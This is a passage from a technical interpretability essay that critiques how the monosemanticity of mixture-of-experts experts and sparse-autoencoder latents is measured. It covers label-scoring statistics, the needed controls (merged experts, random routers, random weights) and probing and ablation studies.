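The positive share can even change which of two labels gets the higher F1. To convert a result from one share to another, we need the false-alarm rate q, which is the fraction of negatives that the scorer accepts. Precision depends on q, recall and the positive share:

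P = pR / (pR + (1 − p)q)

Solving for q gives

q = R · p/(1 − p) · (1 − P)/P

When 15% of cases are positive, RouterInterp's average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64 imply a false-alarm rate of 0.127. The broad labels' average precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.81 imply a rate of 0.334. The table shows the results for 100 test passages, half positive and half negative, assuming recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

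| | RouterInterp | Broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 positives, 85 negatives: positives accepted | 9.6 | 12.2 |
| 15 positives, 85 negatives: negatives accepted | 10.8 | 28.4 |
| 15 positives, 85 negatives: F1 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 50 positives, 50 negatives: positives accepted | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| 50 positives, 50 negatives: negatives accepted | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| 50 positives, 50 negatives: F1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

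RouterInterp scores clearly higher than the broad labels when 15% of the passages are positives, but lower when 50% are. The order changes at about 39%. A more precise label does better when most passages are negatives, because false alarms then lower the score a lot. Missed positives matter more when half the passages are positives.

This calculation is only an illustration because it uses precision and recall averaged over many experts. The F1 of those averages differs from the average F1, which is why the table shows 0.54 for RouterInterp while its reported mean is about 0.49. We would need the results for each expert to know whether RouterInterp would lose in a balanced test.

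Lasy and colleagues chose 15% because it is close to the 12.5% of tokens that an average expert receives. This is reasonable for a claim about routing, since a useful label has to exclude the many tokens that go to other experts. But their test items are passages, and a passage of more than a few tokens that never uses a given expert may be quite unusual. If each token were routed independently, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would never use it. The negative passages might therefore differ from the expert's usual text in ways that a random token wouldn't.

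The simplest remedy is to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, since neither depends on the share of positives. Another is to use the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen positive passage above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the share of positives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses the AUC for detection and fuzzing.

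### Other differences between the two tests

The positive share is not the only thing that changed:

| | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive passages | From the expert's top 40 by impact | Any passage with a token for the expert |
| Negative passages | From the top 40s of other experts | Passages with no token for the expert |
| Positives and negatives | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| Scorer | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | GPT-5.6 Luna |
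| Instructions to the scorer | Reject tokens that clearly don't fit the label | Require a specific match between the token's context and the label |

The scorer in the re-test rated each match from 0 to 4, using a prompt that warned against false positives. Lasy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or more as a yes. Since a 2 means a plausible but ambiguous or incomplete match, the test is slightly less strict than the prompt suggests. It is still stricter than the original test, because a token that merely appears in the label gets a 1, which counts as a no.

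The choice of positive passages probably matters more than the scorer's instructions. Herbst and colleagues wrote their labels to describe where an expert has a large impact, but the re-test measures how well those labels predict routing. For the imaginary expert from the second section, LaTeX was 10% of the tokens but 87% of the total impact. Suppose its label is "LaTeX" and one positive passage in ten fits it. The label could score 1.0 in a test on top passages, but its recall in a test on routing would be about 0.1, and its F1 would be only 0.18 even with perfect precision.

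Such a label could score zero by chance, since the probability that none of 15 random positives contains LaTeX is 0.9^15, or 21%. A label that scores zero in the re-test may therefore still accurately describe a small part of what the expert receives, the part on which the expert has the most effect. One could check this by keeping the re-test's scorer and share of positives but drawing the positives in proportion to the expert's impact. If the labels of Herbst and colleagues then scored well, the disagreement would come mostly from the difference between what is routed to an expert and where the expert has impact. If they still scored badly, the labels would also have missed much of what the experts write.

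### Checking the scorer against people

All of these results depend on the scorer's judgement of whether a token fits a label. Lasy and colleagues compared the scorer's judgements with people's, using six passages for each of 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Two people judged each of the 150 passages without knowing the scorer's answers. The two agreed with each other on 80.7% of the passages, and agreement between people and the scorer was 85.7%.

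Some agreement would occur by chance, because most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between people and the scorer, each with an uncertainty of about 0.15. The scorer therefore seems to apply these labels about as consistently as a person does. The study is small, covers one layer of one model, and does not test the more lenient scorer used in the original experiment.

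These figures also suggest that people find the labels hard to apply, which limits how high any label can score. Suppose a label is perfect but the scorer misjudges 14.3% of positives and 14.3% of negatives, the rate at which it disagreed with people. F1 would be 0.86 in a test with equal numbers of each. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the scorer would mark about 13 of the positives and 12 of the negatives as matching the label, and F1 would be 0.64. Disagreement with a person isn't always an error, and errors may not be equally common among positives and negatives, so the real limit could be higher or lower. But RouterInterp's score of 0.60 on OLMoE may be closer to the best possible score than it appears.

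## How a label score can rise without a purer expert

A scorer's errors can lower a label score, but other parts of the procedure can raise it. A measure of purity is gameable if an experimenter's choice or a pressure in the model's training can raise it, even unintentionally, without changing purity. For example, increasing the share of positive examples from 15% to 50% raises the F1 of a scorer that accepts everything, even though the experts are unchanged.

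This matters more because some researchers treat the label score as a measure of purity rather than a test of labels. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) score the latents of sparse autoencoders and write that a high score indicates "a single, coherent concept, which is the definition of high monosemanticity". *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports label scores for neurons under the heading "Monosemanticity".

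### Merging two experts

Suppose we treat two unrelated experts from one layer, one that closes LaTeX brackets and one that handles the names of herbs and spices, as a single expert that is active on a token whenever either original is. Its label is "closing LaTeX brackets, or names of herbs and spices". If the two original labels were good, this one is good too, because a scorer can use it to decide which passages to accept. But the merged expert is less pure than either original, so a measure of monosemanticity should drop sharply, while a measure of how well words can describe an expert need not drop much.

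Suppose each original label fits 90% of its own expert's passages and, independently, 5% of all other passages. Each expert supplies an equal share of the positives, which make up half of the test passages.

| Experts merged | Share of positives from any one expert | F1 with all the labels joined by "or" | F1 with one expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
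| 4 | 25% | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.82 | 0.26 |

With a joined label, an expert that responds to eight unrelated concepts still scores 0.82, above the 0.8 that most experts exceeded in the test by Herbst and colleagues. The joined score falls only because false alarms add up across the labels. If each label fitted 1% of other passages instead of 5%, merging eight experts would lower F1 only from 0.94 to 0.91. The score in the last column is much closer to a measure of purity, because a label for one concept can't cover the others.

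None of the studies of experts discussed so far reports a merged-expert control. Lasy and colleagues come closest, though unintentionally. They tell their scorer that a label can join many unrelated patterns with "OR", and that a marked token needs to match only one. Labels of this kind scored best in their re-test, even though Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts are highly polysemantic.

The control would need little compute and no new training. In a layer of OLMoE, one could pair the 64 experts at random and run the 32 pairs through the same explainer and scorer as the single experts. The negatives should be individual marked tokens rather than whole passages, since most passages contain tokens routed to at least one expert in a pair. If random pairs score nearly as well as single experts, a high score is no evidence that an expert has one meaning. Merging related experts, such as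 two that handle different kinds of bracket, would also help, because a measure of monosemanticity should penalise unrelated pairs more than related ones.

The test should use the same kind of positives as the original test, and then a random sample. If one expert in a pair has a much larger impact than the other, the top passages will contain only the first expert's text. The pair would then score as well as that expert alone, even if its label names only one concept.

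Forbidding "or" in labels works only if the test also penalizes labels that are too broad, because an explainer can cover several alternatives with a broad noun such as "terminology". Herbst and colleagues impose a similar restriction by asking for a single hypothesis of at most 12 words, but 12 words are enough to name both brackets and spices, and some of their labels do list alternatives.

Making a label longer can also raise its score. Lasy and colleagues wrote labels for the same gpt-oss-20b experts from 1, 5, 15, 25 and 45 latents per expert. The labels grew roughly in line with the number of latents, and their scores rose at every step, steeply at first and then slowly. Going from 25 latents to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average label and about 0.03 to its score.

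Differences in label length make it harder to compare methods. The labels that Lasy and colleagues took from the method of Herbst and colleagues were limited to 12 words, while their own had no limit, so some of the difference in score may come from length. Their comparison with labels from passages ranked by routing score is fairer, because the instructions for both sets of labels let the length depend on the data.

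A fair comparison gives every method the same number of words per label and reports the score at several lengths. If an expert has one simple meaning, a few words should get most of the available score, while the score for an expert with many themes should keep rising as the label names more of them. But a steady rise doesn't prove that an expert is mixed, because extra words can also describe one complicated concept more precisely.

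### Testing beyond the strongest examples

When an explainer writes a label from top passages, the test is easy if the scorer's positive examples are also top passages. Xu and colleagues scored latents at several quantiles of activation, where a higher quantile means that a token needs a stronger activation to count. Scores rose at higher quantiles for every type of autoencoder they tested. Raising the threshold doesn't change the latent, so the higher scores don't mean that the latents became more monosemantic.

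*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares label scores computed on a mix of top-activating and random text fragments with scores computed on random fragments alone. The random-only scores were significantly lower, but the learned latents still beat the baselines, especially in early layers. The top-activating fragments therefore inflated the scores but did not account for the whole difference between methods.

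*Sparse Transformer* samples positives in proportion to activation, which can give a high score to a label that misses one of a neuron's concepts. Suppose a neuron is active equally often on two concepts, with a strength of 9 on A and 1 on B. About nine of every ten positives will be A, so a label that names only A and rejects all ten negatives will have an accuracy of about 0.95. If positives were drawn evenly from all active tokens, about five of the ten would be A, and the accuracy would be about 0.75. The higher score is fair for a claim about the neuron's total activation, but it is weak evidence that the neuron responds to only one concept.

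Training can raise a label score through the same weakness. Suppose an expert receives A and B tokens equally often, with an average impact of 4 on each. If further training raises the average for A to 6, B almost disappears from the top passages and the label "A" scores better. The router still sends the expert as many B tokens as before, and B still makes up 40% of its impact. A developer who used label scores to choose between model designs could therefore favor experts that have a much stronger impact on one theme than on their others.

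Huang and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They treated a label as the claim that a neuron is active on all text that refers to a concept and no other text. When they tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in a version of GPT-2 this way, even the most confident labels had high error rates.

For an expert, the first half of that claim is closer to exclusivity, and the second half is about purity. In a detection test with a label for one concept, recall is the share of the expert's own text that fits the label, so it estimates purity. Precision falls when text that fits the label goes to other experts, so it depends partly on exclusivity. F1 combines the two, so a pure expert that shares its concept with other experts can get a low score.

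The best reason to report precision and recall separately is that a broad label can easily raise recall without the expert being any purer. High recall is evidence that an expert is monosemantic only if the label names one concept, the positives are a fair sample of the expert's tokens, and the label rejects text outside that concept.

### Easy negatives and lenient scorers

Whether a test reveals that a label is too broad depends on the negatives. Suppose an expert closes brackets in formulas, its label is just "mathematics", and the test has equal numbers of positives and negatives. The label fits every positive. If the negatives are random text and 3% of them are mathematical, F1 is 0.99. If the negatives are all mathematical passages on which the expert is inactive, the scorer accepts those too, and F1 is 0.67, the same as for a scorer that always answers yes.

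Hard negatives are passages that resemble the positives but do not activate the unit. Lasy and colleagues show them to the explainer, but draw the scorer's negatives at random from the passages that never use the expert. A label's score therefore depends little on whether it captures the fine distinctions between the positives and the hard negatives.

Another version of their method shows the explainer the same token in a different context, where the expert is not active. A scorer could use such examples as hard negatives to check whether a label like "an opening bracket after a function name in Python" picks out the context or merely the bracket.

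The difficulty of hard negatives depends on how a researcher finds them, so scores from two studies may not be comparable. It would be sensible to report results on random negatives as well. Hard negatives also don't penalize disjunctions whose parts are precise. A label for LaTeX brackets and spices could correctly exclude every other kind of bracket and every vegetable, even though the expert would still handle two unrelated kinds of token.

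A lenient scorer inflates a label's score most when the negatives are easy. If it accepts anything loosely related to the label, it finds more of the positives but raises few false alarms, because the negatives are too unlike the label to be accepted often. This effect is hard to see in a single F1 score, which depends on the chosen cut-off between yes and no. A stricter cut-off would find fewer positives and raise fewer false alarms.

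One fix is to report results at every cut-off, or the AUC, which summarises them. Another is to have the scorer check each expert's passages against a label written for a different expert. The share of passages it still marks as matching shows how much it accepts regardless of the expert. This control would also expose labels that would fit many experts almost equally well, such as "specialised terminology".

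### Labels that name a common token

A label can also score well if it names a single common token. Suppose 40% of the tokens an expert receives are commas and the other 60% belong to dozens of unrelated themes. Lasy and colleagues mark all of an expert's tokens in a positive passage, and the scorer accepts the passage if at least one of them fits the label. With four marked tokens per passage, and assuming commas don't cluster, the chance that at least one is a comma is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If the router sends nearly every comma to this expert, the negative passages contain almost no commas. The label "commas" then has a recall of 0.87, a precision near 1 and an F1 of 0.93, even though it fits only 40% of the expert's tokens.

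Marking one randomly chosen token in each passage fixes this, because recall then falls to 0.40, the true share. Negatives that contain the same token also help, as does a comparison with a plain list of the expert's most common tokens, which Lasy and colleagues included in their re-test.

### Labels for models that have learned nothing

Even a network with random weights treats two occurrences of the same word similarly, so a unit in it can respond to one word without having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores differ between such units and learned ones. They trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

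| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | No difference |
| All weights random | Random numbers with the same mean and variance replace every weight matrix |
| Random except for embeddings | The same, but the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back keep their trained values |
| Step 0 | The model as it was before training |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs |

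Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the model's vectors have entries, with 32 active on each token. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and score them by fuzzing, with results measured by AUC. For the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the random versions overlap, while the noise control is close to chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models.

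The random versions' latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. One, from a model with entirely random weights, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This latent is pure only if a concept can be a string of letters, because "Stark" means something different in each example. Its label describes people or entities that possess or have authority over something, which fits neither the string nor its meanings.

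Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained model from the random ones by a different measure, the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens. It is zero if the latent activates on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, where latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that activated on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

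Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that, in single-layer models, label scores did separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results for small models. Earlier research using SAEs on chess models also found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a poor guide to language, where each concept comes up rarely and the sparse structure of the text matches its meaning. A random network may preserve that structure, so the SAE would be correctly describing something already in the text.

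Their results show that we can't infer learned concepts from a high average score alone, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead, mainly using Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each version of the SAE, they took 200 random latents and had GPT-4o-mini label each one from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. They then tested each label on 50 passages that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random passages that don't. The labels' average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for a version whose latents' directions had to stay near their random starting points.

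That comparison is less damaging than it sounds. "Near" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a latent that started nearly orthogonal to a real feature could reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was also trained without this limit.

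A stricter version froze the encoder at random values, so training could adjust only each latent's threshold and the vector it adds to the output. About 30% of these latents still had an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. This result bears most on experts, because a router also compares the token's vector with one direction per expert. It suggests that random directions in a trained model would sometimes select sets of tokens that can be described, but much less often than learned directions would.

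The equivalent control for experts is a random router. One would take the vectors that OLMoE's router reads, score them with a random matrix of the same size, and record which eight experts it would have chosen for each token. The experts don't have to run if the labels concern only routing. One may need to subtract the average vector first, because otherwise the random matrix could send most tokens to the same few experts. If labels for the random router's experts scored as well as labels for the real ones, the scores would reflect how the model arranges its vectors rather than what the router has learned.

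Controls can also support a measure. In *Sparse Transformer*, 100 random neurons from a model that allows only a few neurons to be active had an average label accuracy of 0.866. The average was 0.667 for an ordinary model with equally wide layers and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The scores therefore reflect a real property of the neurons, but it is less certain that this property is purity, because a sparse neuron could be easier to describe and still have two or three meanings.

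### Choosing the best expert afterwards

Finally, a researcher can score many experts and present the best. Suppose a layer has 64 experts, each with a label whose true accuracy is 0.7, and each label is tested on 20 passages. There is a 90% chance that at least one label will get 18 or more right just by chance. Its expert would seem well understood, with a score of at least 0.9, but the label would score about 0.7 on new passages.

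The same problem affects searches for the unit that best matches a known concept. Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text. In one setting, latents with frozen random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as fully trained ones, and those with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. With 73,728 latents to choose from, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. A layer of 64 experts has far fewer candidates, but Monet has more, with 262,144 experts.

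Researchers can also choose which layer to report. Lasy and colleagues' scores on gpt-oss-20b range from 0.45 to 0.54, depending on the layer and on which of two SAEs they used. They report every combination, but quoting only the best layer would raise the score as much as many improvements in method do.

Picking the experts and layers at random before the test avoids the problem. A researcher who still wants to show the best examples can get an unbiased score for each by testing them again on fresh passages, as long as none are dropped for scoring badly.

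## What probes and ablations show about an expert

Most probes and ablations start from a concept the researcher has chosen, such as LaTeX superscripts or questions about chemistry, whereas a label score starts from an expert and tests a description of it. A probe tests which parts of the model track the concept, and an ablation removes some parts to see whether the model needs them to handle the concept. These methods don't depend on an explainer's guess, but they can't find a concept the researcher didn't think of.

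### Predicting a concept from a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a concept is present. In k-sparse probing, it can use only k neurons. Herbst and colleagues gave each neuron j a score based on its activation h_j:

a_j = |mean of h_j with the concept − mean of h_j without it|

The probe is a logistic regression trained on the k neurons with the highest scores. It predicts whether the concept is present from a weighted sum of their activations. If one neuron tracks the concept closely, F1 is already high at k = 1. If the model spreads the concept over thirty neurons, F1 is low at k = 1 and rises as k grows.

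They ran this test on six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, using 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX concepts, 20 code concepts and 10 simple properties of a token, such as containing a digit. Each concept had 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and a quarter of the data was kept for testing. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert of the mixture-of-experts models. An expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. For each concept, they reported the best layer and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert in that layer.

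Experts had the largest advantage at k = 1, where they often had nearly perfect F1 scores and dense layers scored poorly. The advantage appeared in all four groups of concepts. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models with sparser routing did better. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts per token, was the weakest mixture-of-experts model but still beat comparable dense models.

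At k = 1, the results include only one neuron per concept from each model, so they cover at most 58 of OLMoE's 1,048,576 expert neurons. Herbst and colleagues describe this as a comparison between upper bounds, and it doesn't measure how monosemantic a typical neuron is.

A perfect probe score doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds equally to LaTeX superscripts and to Korean text. The LaTeX examples came from scientific papers, which contain almost no Korean, so the neuron would seem to respond only to superscripts. Even if 2% of the negatives were Korean, F1 would still be 0.99. A better test of purity would count the unrelated concepts each neuron predicts, using negatives from every kind of text.

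### The advantage of having many experts

Choosing the best expert for each concept favours models with many experts. At k = 1, the search compares one neuron from each dense layer but one from every expert in a mixture-of-experts layer.

| Model | Experts active per token | Networks searched (layers × experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Six dense models | all | 16 to 36 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 |
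| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9.1% | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.2% | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3% | 6,144 |

The models with sparser routing also have more experts to search, so the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to routing could come partly from searching more experts. Their comparison of OLMoE with OLMo-7B doesn't rule this out, because OLMoE has 1,024 networks to search and OLMo-7B has 32.

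The test samples for experts are also smaller. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, the best of 1,024 expert probes would score about 90% by luck, while the best of 16 dense-layer probes would score about 82%. Choosing the best probe on separate data would remove this effect, but Herbst and colleagues don't describe doing so.

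Filtering the tokens by expert can also change the share of tokens that contain the concept. If the router sends an expert 450 tokens with the concept and 50 without it, a probe that always predicts the concept would have an F1 of 0.95, even if no neuron tracked the concept. The same probe would score 0.67 on the balanced data for a dense layer. The higher score would be evidence about the router, but not about the neurons. Picking the expert with the highest F1 favours experts with this kind of imbalance, and the paper describes no step that restores the balance.

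A fair control would cut each dense layer into random blocks of 1,024 neurons, give each block a random eighth of the tokens, and search the blocks as if they were experts. It would also use the AUC instead of F1. Experts might well keep some of their advantage, but we don't know how much.

### From clean neurons to coherent experts

Herbst and colleagues use the probing results to argue that whole experts should be interpretable, a property they call "modular monosemanticity". Their argument has two stated premises, and it needs a third that they leave implicit:

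1. The neurons in an expert mostly respond to one concept each.
2. The router sends the expert only a related family of tokens.
3. Neurons that respond to a related family of tokens together perform one task.

If all three are true, the expert performs one task and a short label can describe it. The evidence for clean neurons is limited to the best neuron for each concept. The premise about the router fits their own measurements poorly. They scored the tokens each expert receives in the same way as those it promotes, with 0 again meaning that the expert matches its layer's average. They give detailed results for three OLMoE experts:

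| Expert | Tokens received, 10 clusters | Tokens received, 5,000 clusters | Tokens promoted, 10 clusters | Tokens promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Completes role-playing-game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Detects letter patterns in names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The LaTeX expert has the clearest role of the three, but the mix of tokens it receives is close to the layer's average. Herbst and colleagues explain that it "receives all kinds of tokens", and that the game expert receives mostly common connecting words. These scores ignore context, so the router could still be selecting ordinary tokens that appear inside formulas or game rules. But they don't support the premise. The expert for letter patterns has the least distinctive output, even though its routing scores are among the highest in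 the model.

An expert that handles a related family of tokens, such as legal text, doesn't necessarily perform a single task. Completing a case citation and choosing the verb in a contract are different tasks, and one expert could have separate neurons for each.

The conclusion could be true even if the argument fails, since an expert with mixed inputs can still have one meaning in the output sense. Evidence for that has to come from the expert's own labels or from tests of how the expert affects the model's predictions.

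### Deleting an expert from an image classifier

In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield and colleagues measured what image classifiers lose without a given expert. They fine-tuned two existing image models, CLIP and DINO, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image. They then set one expert's weights to zero, left everything else alone and measured accuracy on every class again. The polysemanticity score, introduced earlier, is the distance between the resulting losses and the ideal of losing all accuracy on one class and none on the rest. These are its values in some simple cases:

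| Effect of deleting the expert | Score |
|---|---|
| One class loses all its accuracy | 0 |
| One class loses half | 0.5 |
| One class loses 5% | 0.95 |
| Two classes lose everything | 1 |
| Five classes lose everything | 2 |

The average score fell steadily as the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024. This happened with both image models, whether the experts formed the last layer or the one before it. In individual deletions, the damage was also concentrated on fewer classes when there were more experts.

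This is direct evidence that larger numbers of experts divide the classes more finely. But the score would also fall as experts were added if the division were arbitrary. If 32 experts shared 1,000 classes evenly, without overlap and regardless of what the images show, each would serve about 31 classes and score 5.5. The score would be 1.7 with 256 experts and 0 with 1,024, when no expert would need more than one class. The fall therefore doesn't show that the classes served by a single expert are related. Comparing the classes damaged by each deletion with random sets of the same size could test that.

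The average also leaves out every expert whose deletion changes no class's accuracy. Some of these may do nothing, but others may have a duplicate that takes over, and a duplicated expert could be pure or mixed. We can't tell from the average whether the experts it includes are typical.

Oldfield and colleagues call class labels an imperfect proxy, and they didn't compute the score for language models because nobody has labels fine enough for text. Instead, they tried to steer a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer by adding an expert's vector to each token's activations. Four hand-picked experts steered the text towards the weather, police violence, programming and foreign politics. Many others had no such interpretable effect.

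### Removing experts from Monet by subject

Monet's experts are small and numerous, so Park and colleagues removed them in large groups. They assigned experts to subjects using the twofold rule described earlier, which compares an expert's routing probabilities for different subjects. They then removed all the experts assigned to one subject at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose questions they sorted into 14 subjects.

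The 1.4-billion-parameter model reuses its routing across groups of four layers, which gives six sets of 262,144 experts. About 32% of them met the rule for some subject. Removing a subject's experts had these effects, shown here for seven of the 14:

| Subject removed | Experts removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean change in other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2.5% | 40.5% | 35.8% | −0.42 |
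| Business | 1.5% | 47.5% | 42.9% | −0.05 |
| Chemistry | 1.9% | 29.6% | 24.1% | −0.28 |
| Computer science | 1.8% | 28.3% | 27.3% | −0.51 |
| History | 7.5% | 39.3% | 37.2% | −0.21 |
| Law | 3.0% | 32.1% | 31.3% | −0.20 |
| Mathematics | 1.1% | 25.3% | 22.2% | +0.03 |

Across all 14 subjects, the target subject lost 2.7 points on average and the others lost 0.2. The losses were less selective in two comparison models. In OLMoE, the target lost 4.9 points on average and the others lost 2.2. In a dense model, the average losses were 2.2 points for the target and 1.1 for the others.

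The OLMoE results aren't directly comparable because Park and colleagues had to select experts differently. None met the twofold rule for any subject, so they removed the experts that most often had the highest activation on a subject. OLMoE also has only 64 experts per layer. Even so, it produced one of the cleanest results: removing its computer science experts lowered performance by 9.5 points in that subject and by 0.4 on average in the others.

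In several subjects, Monet's scores were so close to chance that they had little room to fall. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the model was barely above that in mathematics before any experts were removed. In biology it scored 15.5 points above guessing and lost 4.7 points when the biology experts were removed, so it kept about 70% of its advantage. Engineering has only 145 questions, so the loss of 4.1 points there amounts to six answers.

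Removing a subject's experts sometimes reduced accuracy more in other subjects than in that one. Without the computer science experts, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in computer science, 1.8 in business and 2.1 in engineering. Removing the physics experts reduced accuracy more in chemistry and business than in physics.

The small average side loss is weaker evidence of purity than it looks, because each group contains thousands of experts. Suppose every removed expert were as useful for one other subject, picked at random, as for its own. If losses add up, the side damage would be spread over the 13 other subjects, and a target loss of 2.7 points would come with an average side loss of 0.2 points. Park and colleagues found these same figures. The twofold rule makes such an even split unlikely, and much of the side loss may be noise, but averages over a group can hide a lot of mixing within it.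 They also can't reveal a role outside the 14 subjects, such as recipes or song lyrics.

### Programming languages and toxicity

The results for programming languages are stronger. Park and colleagues applied the same rule to CodeMonet, a version trained on code, and measured pass@100, an estimate of how often at least one of 100 attempts at a programming problem passes its tests.

| Language removed | Experts removed | pass@100 before | pass@100 after | Mean change in other languages (points) |
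|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 |

Removing the experts for Python, Lua or PHP almost eliminated the model's ability in that language while its ability in the others survived, so the model needs these groups of experts for their languages. It is less clear what the experts contribute. In one example, the model without its Python experts completed a Python function with commands for starting a web server, and in another it wrote a main function in the style of C. The Python experts may keep the model writing in Python, while much of its knowledge of how to solve the problem is stored elsewhere. JavaScript had by far the most experts removed but the smallest loss, so the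 rule for selecting experts doesn't find everything a language depends on.

Park and colleagues calculated the correlation between each expert's routing score and the toxicity of the text, then removed the experts whose correlation exceeded a threshold. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic completion out of 25 from 93% to 77%, while average performance on eight general benchmarks stayed at 47.8%. Removing 14.4% reduced the share to 56%, and the benchmark average fell to 46.7%. On a different set of prompts, removing 1.4% had no effect on hateful text, while removing 5.4% lowered its average score from 0.64 to 0.50.

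The "toxic" experts illustrate how a group can have a clear effect while its members have other functions. One of the four examples in the paper responds to "diseases", "cancers" and "infections", mostly in health advice. Another responds to the first letters of both "idiot" and "idolatries". Both experts correlate with toxicity at about 0.3, and removing them may well make the output less toxic, but neither seems to have toxicity as its single meaning.

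### Testing a label with trigger and target words

Herbst and colleagues tested individual experts with prompts based on the experts' labels. They picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write 20 test cases per expert, and checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". For an expert with a label about retaliation and persistence, one prompt is "After being treated unfairly, he decided to", and the target is "retaliate".

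They then ranked all the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much an expert directly raises or lowers the target word's score. This method applies a linear approximation of the final normalisation step to the expert's output, then multiplies the result by the vector the model uses to score the word.

In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word, or at least among the top eight. On control prompts, which were written for other experts in the same layer, it went unselected by the router 80% of the time. Herbst and colleagues conclude that their method "captures the true causal mechanics of the model".

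Both figures need a baseline. Only eight experts run on each token in OLMoE, and the others contribute exactly zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target word's score at all is in the top eight. The control result is even less informative. The router leaves out 56 of the 64 experts on every token, so an average expert goes unselected 87.5% of the time. The tested experts ran on 20% of control prompts, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. Part of the excess may come from trigger words split into several tokens, because the test uses the token with the highest routing weight. The controls do show that these experts aren't active on everything.

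The attribution also leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, which matters most for layer 4 of a 16-layer model. The test didn't remove the expert, so it can't show whether the model would have predicted the target word without it.

### Having a role and having only one

Even a perfect score on the trigger-and-target test could not show that an expert is monosemantic. Suppose half of an expert's impact falls on statistical terms and half on recipes, but its label mentions only statistics. A language model that writes prompts from this label will write about correlations and p-values. The expert can then pass all 20 cases without being tested on recipes or any other role the label omits.

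The control prompts are unlikely to reveal that the expert also runs on recipes, because they come from the labels of other experts. If one of those labels involved cookery, the expert would run on its prompts, and the result would count as a failed control. The control prompts on which an expert did run are therefore worth reading, because if they share a theme that the label leaves out, the expert may have another role.

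The other experiments have the same gap. A probe for superscripts doesn't test the neuron on Korean, and an exam in 14 subjects has no questions about song lyrics. A single well-controlled result from either may be enough to confirm that a unit has some role, but showing that it has no other role requires a search over everything the unit does.

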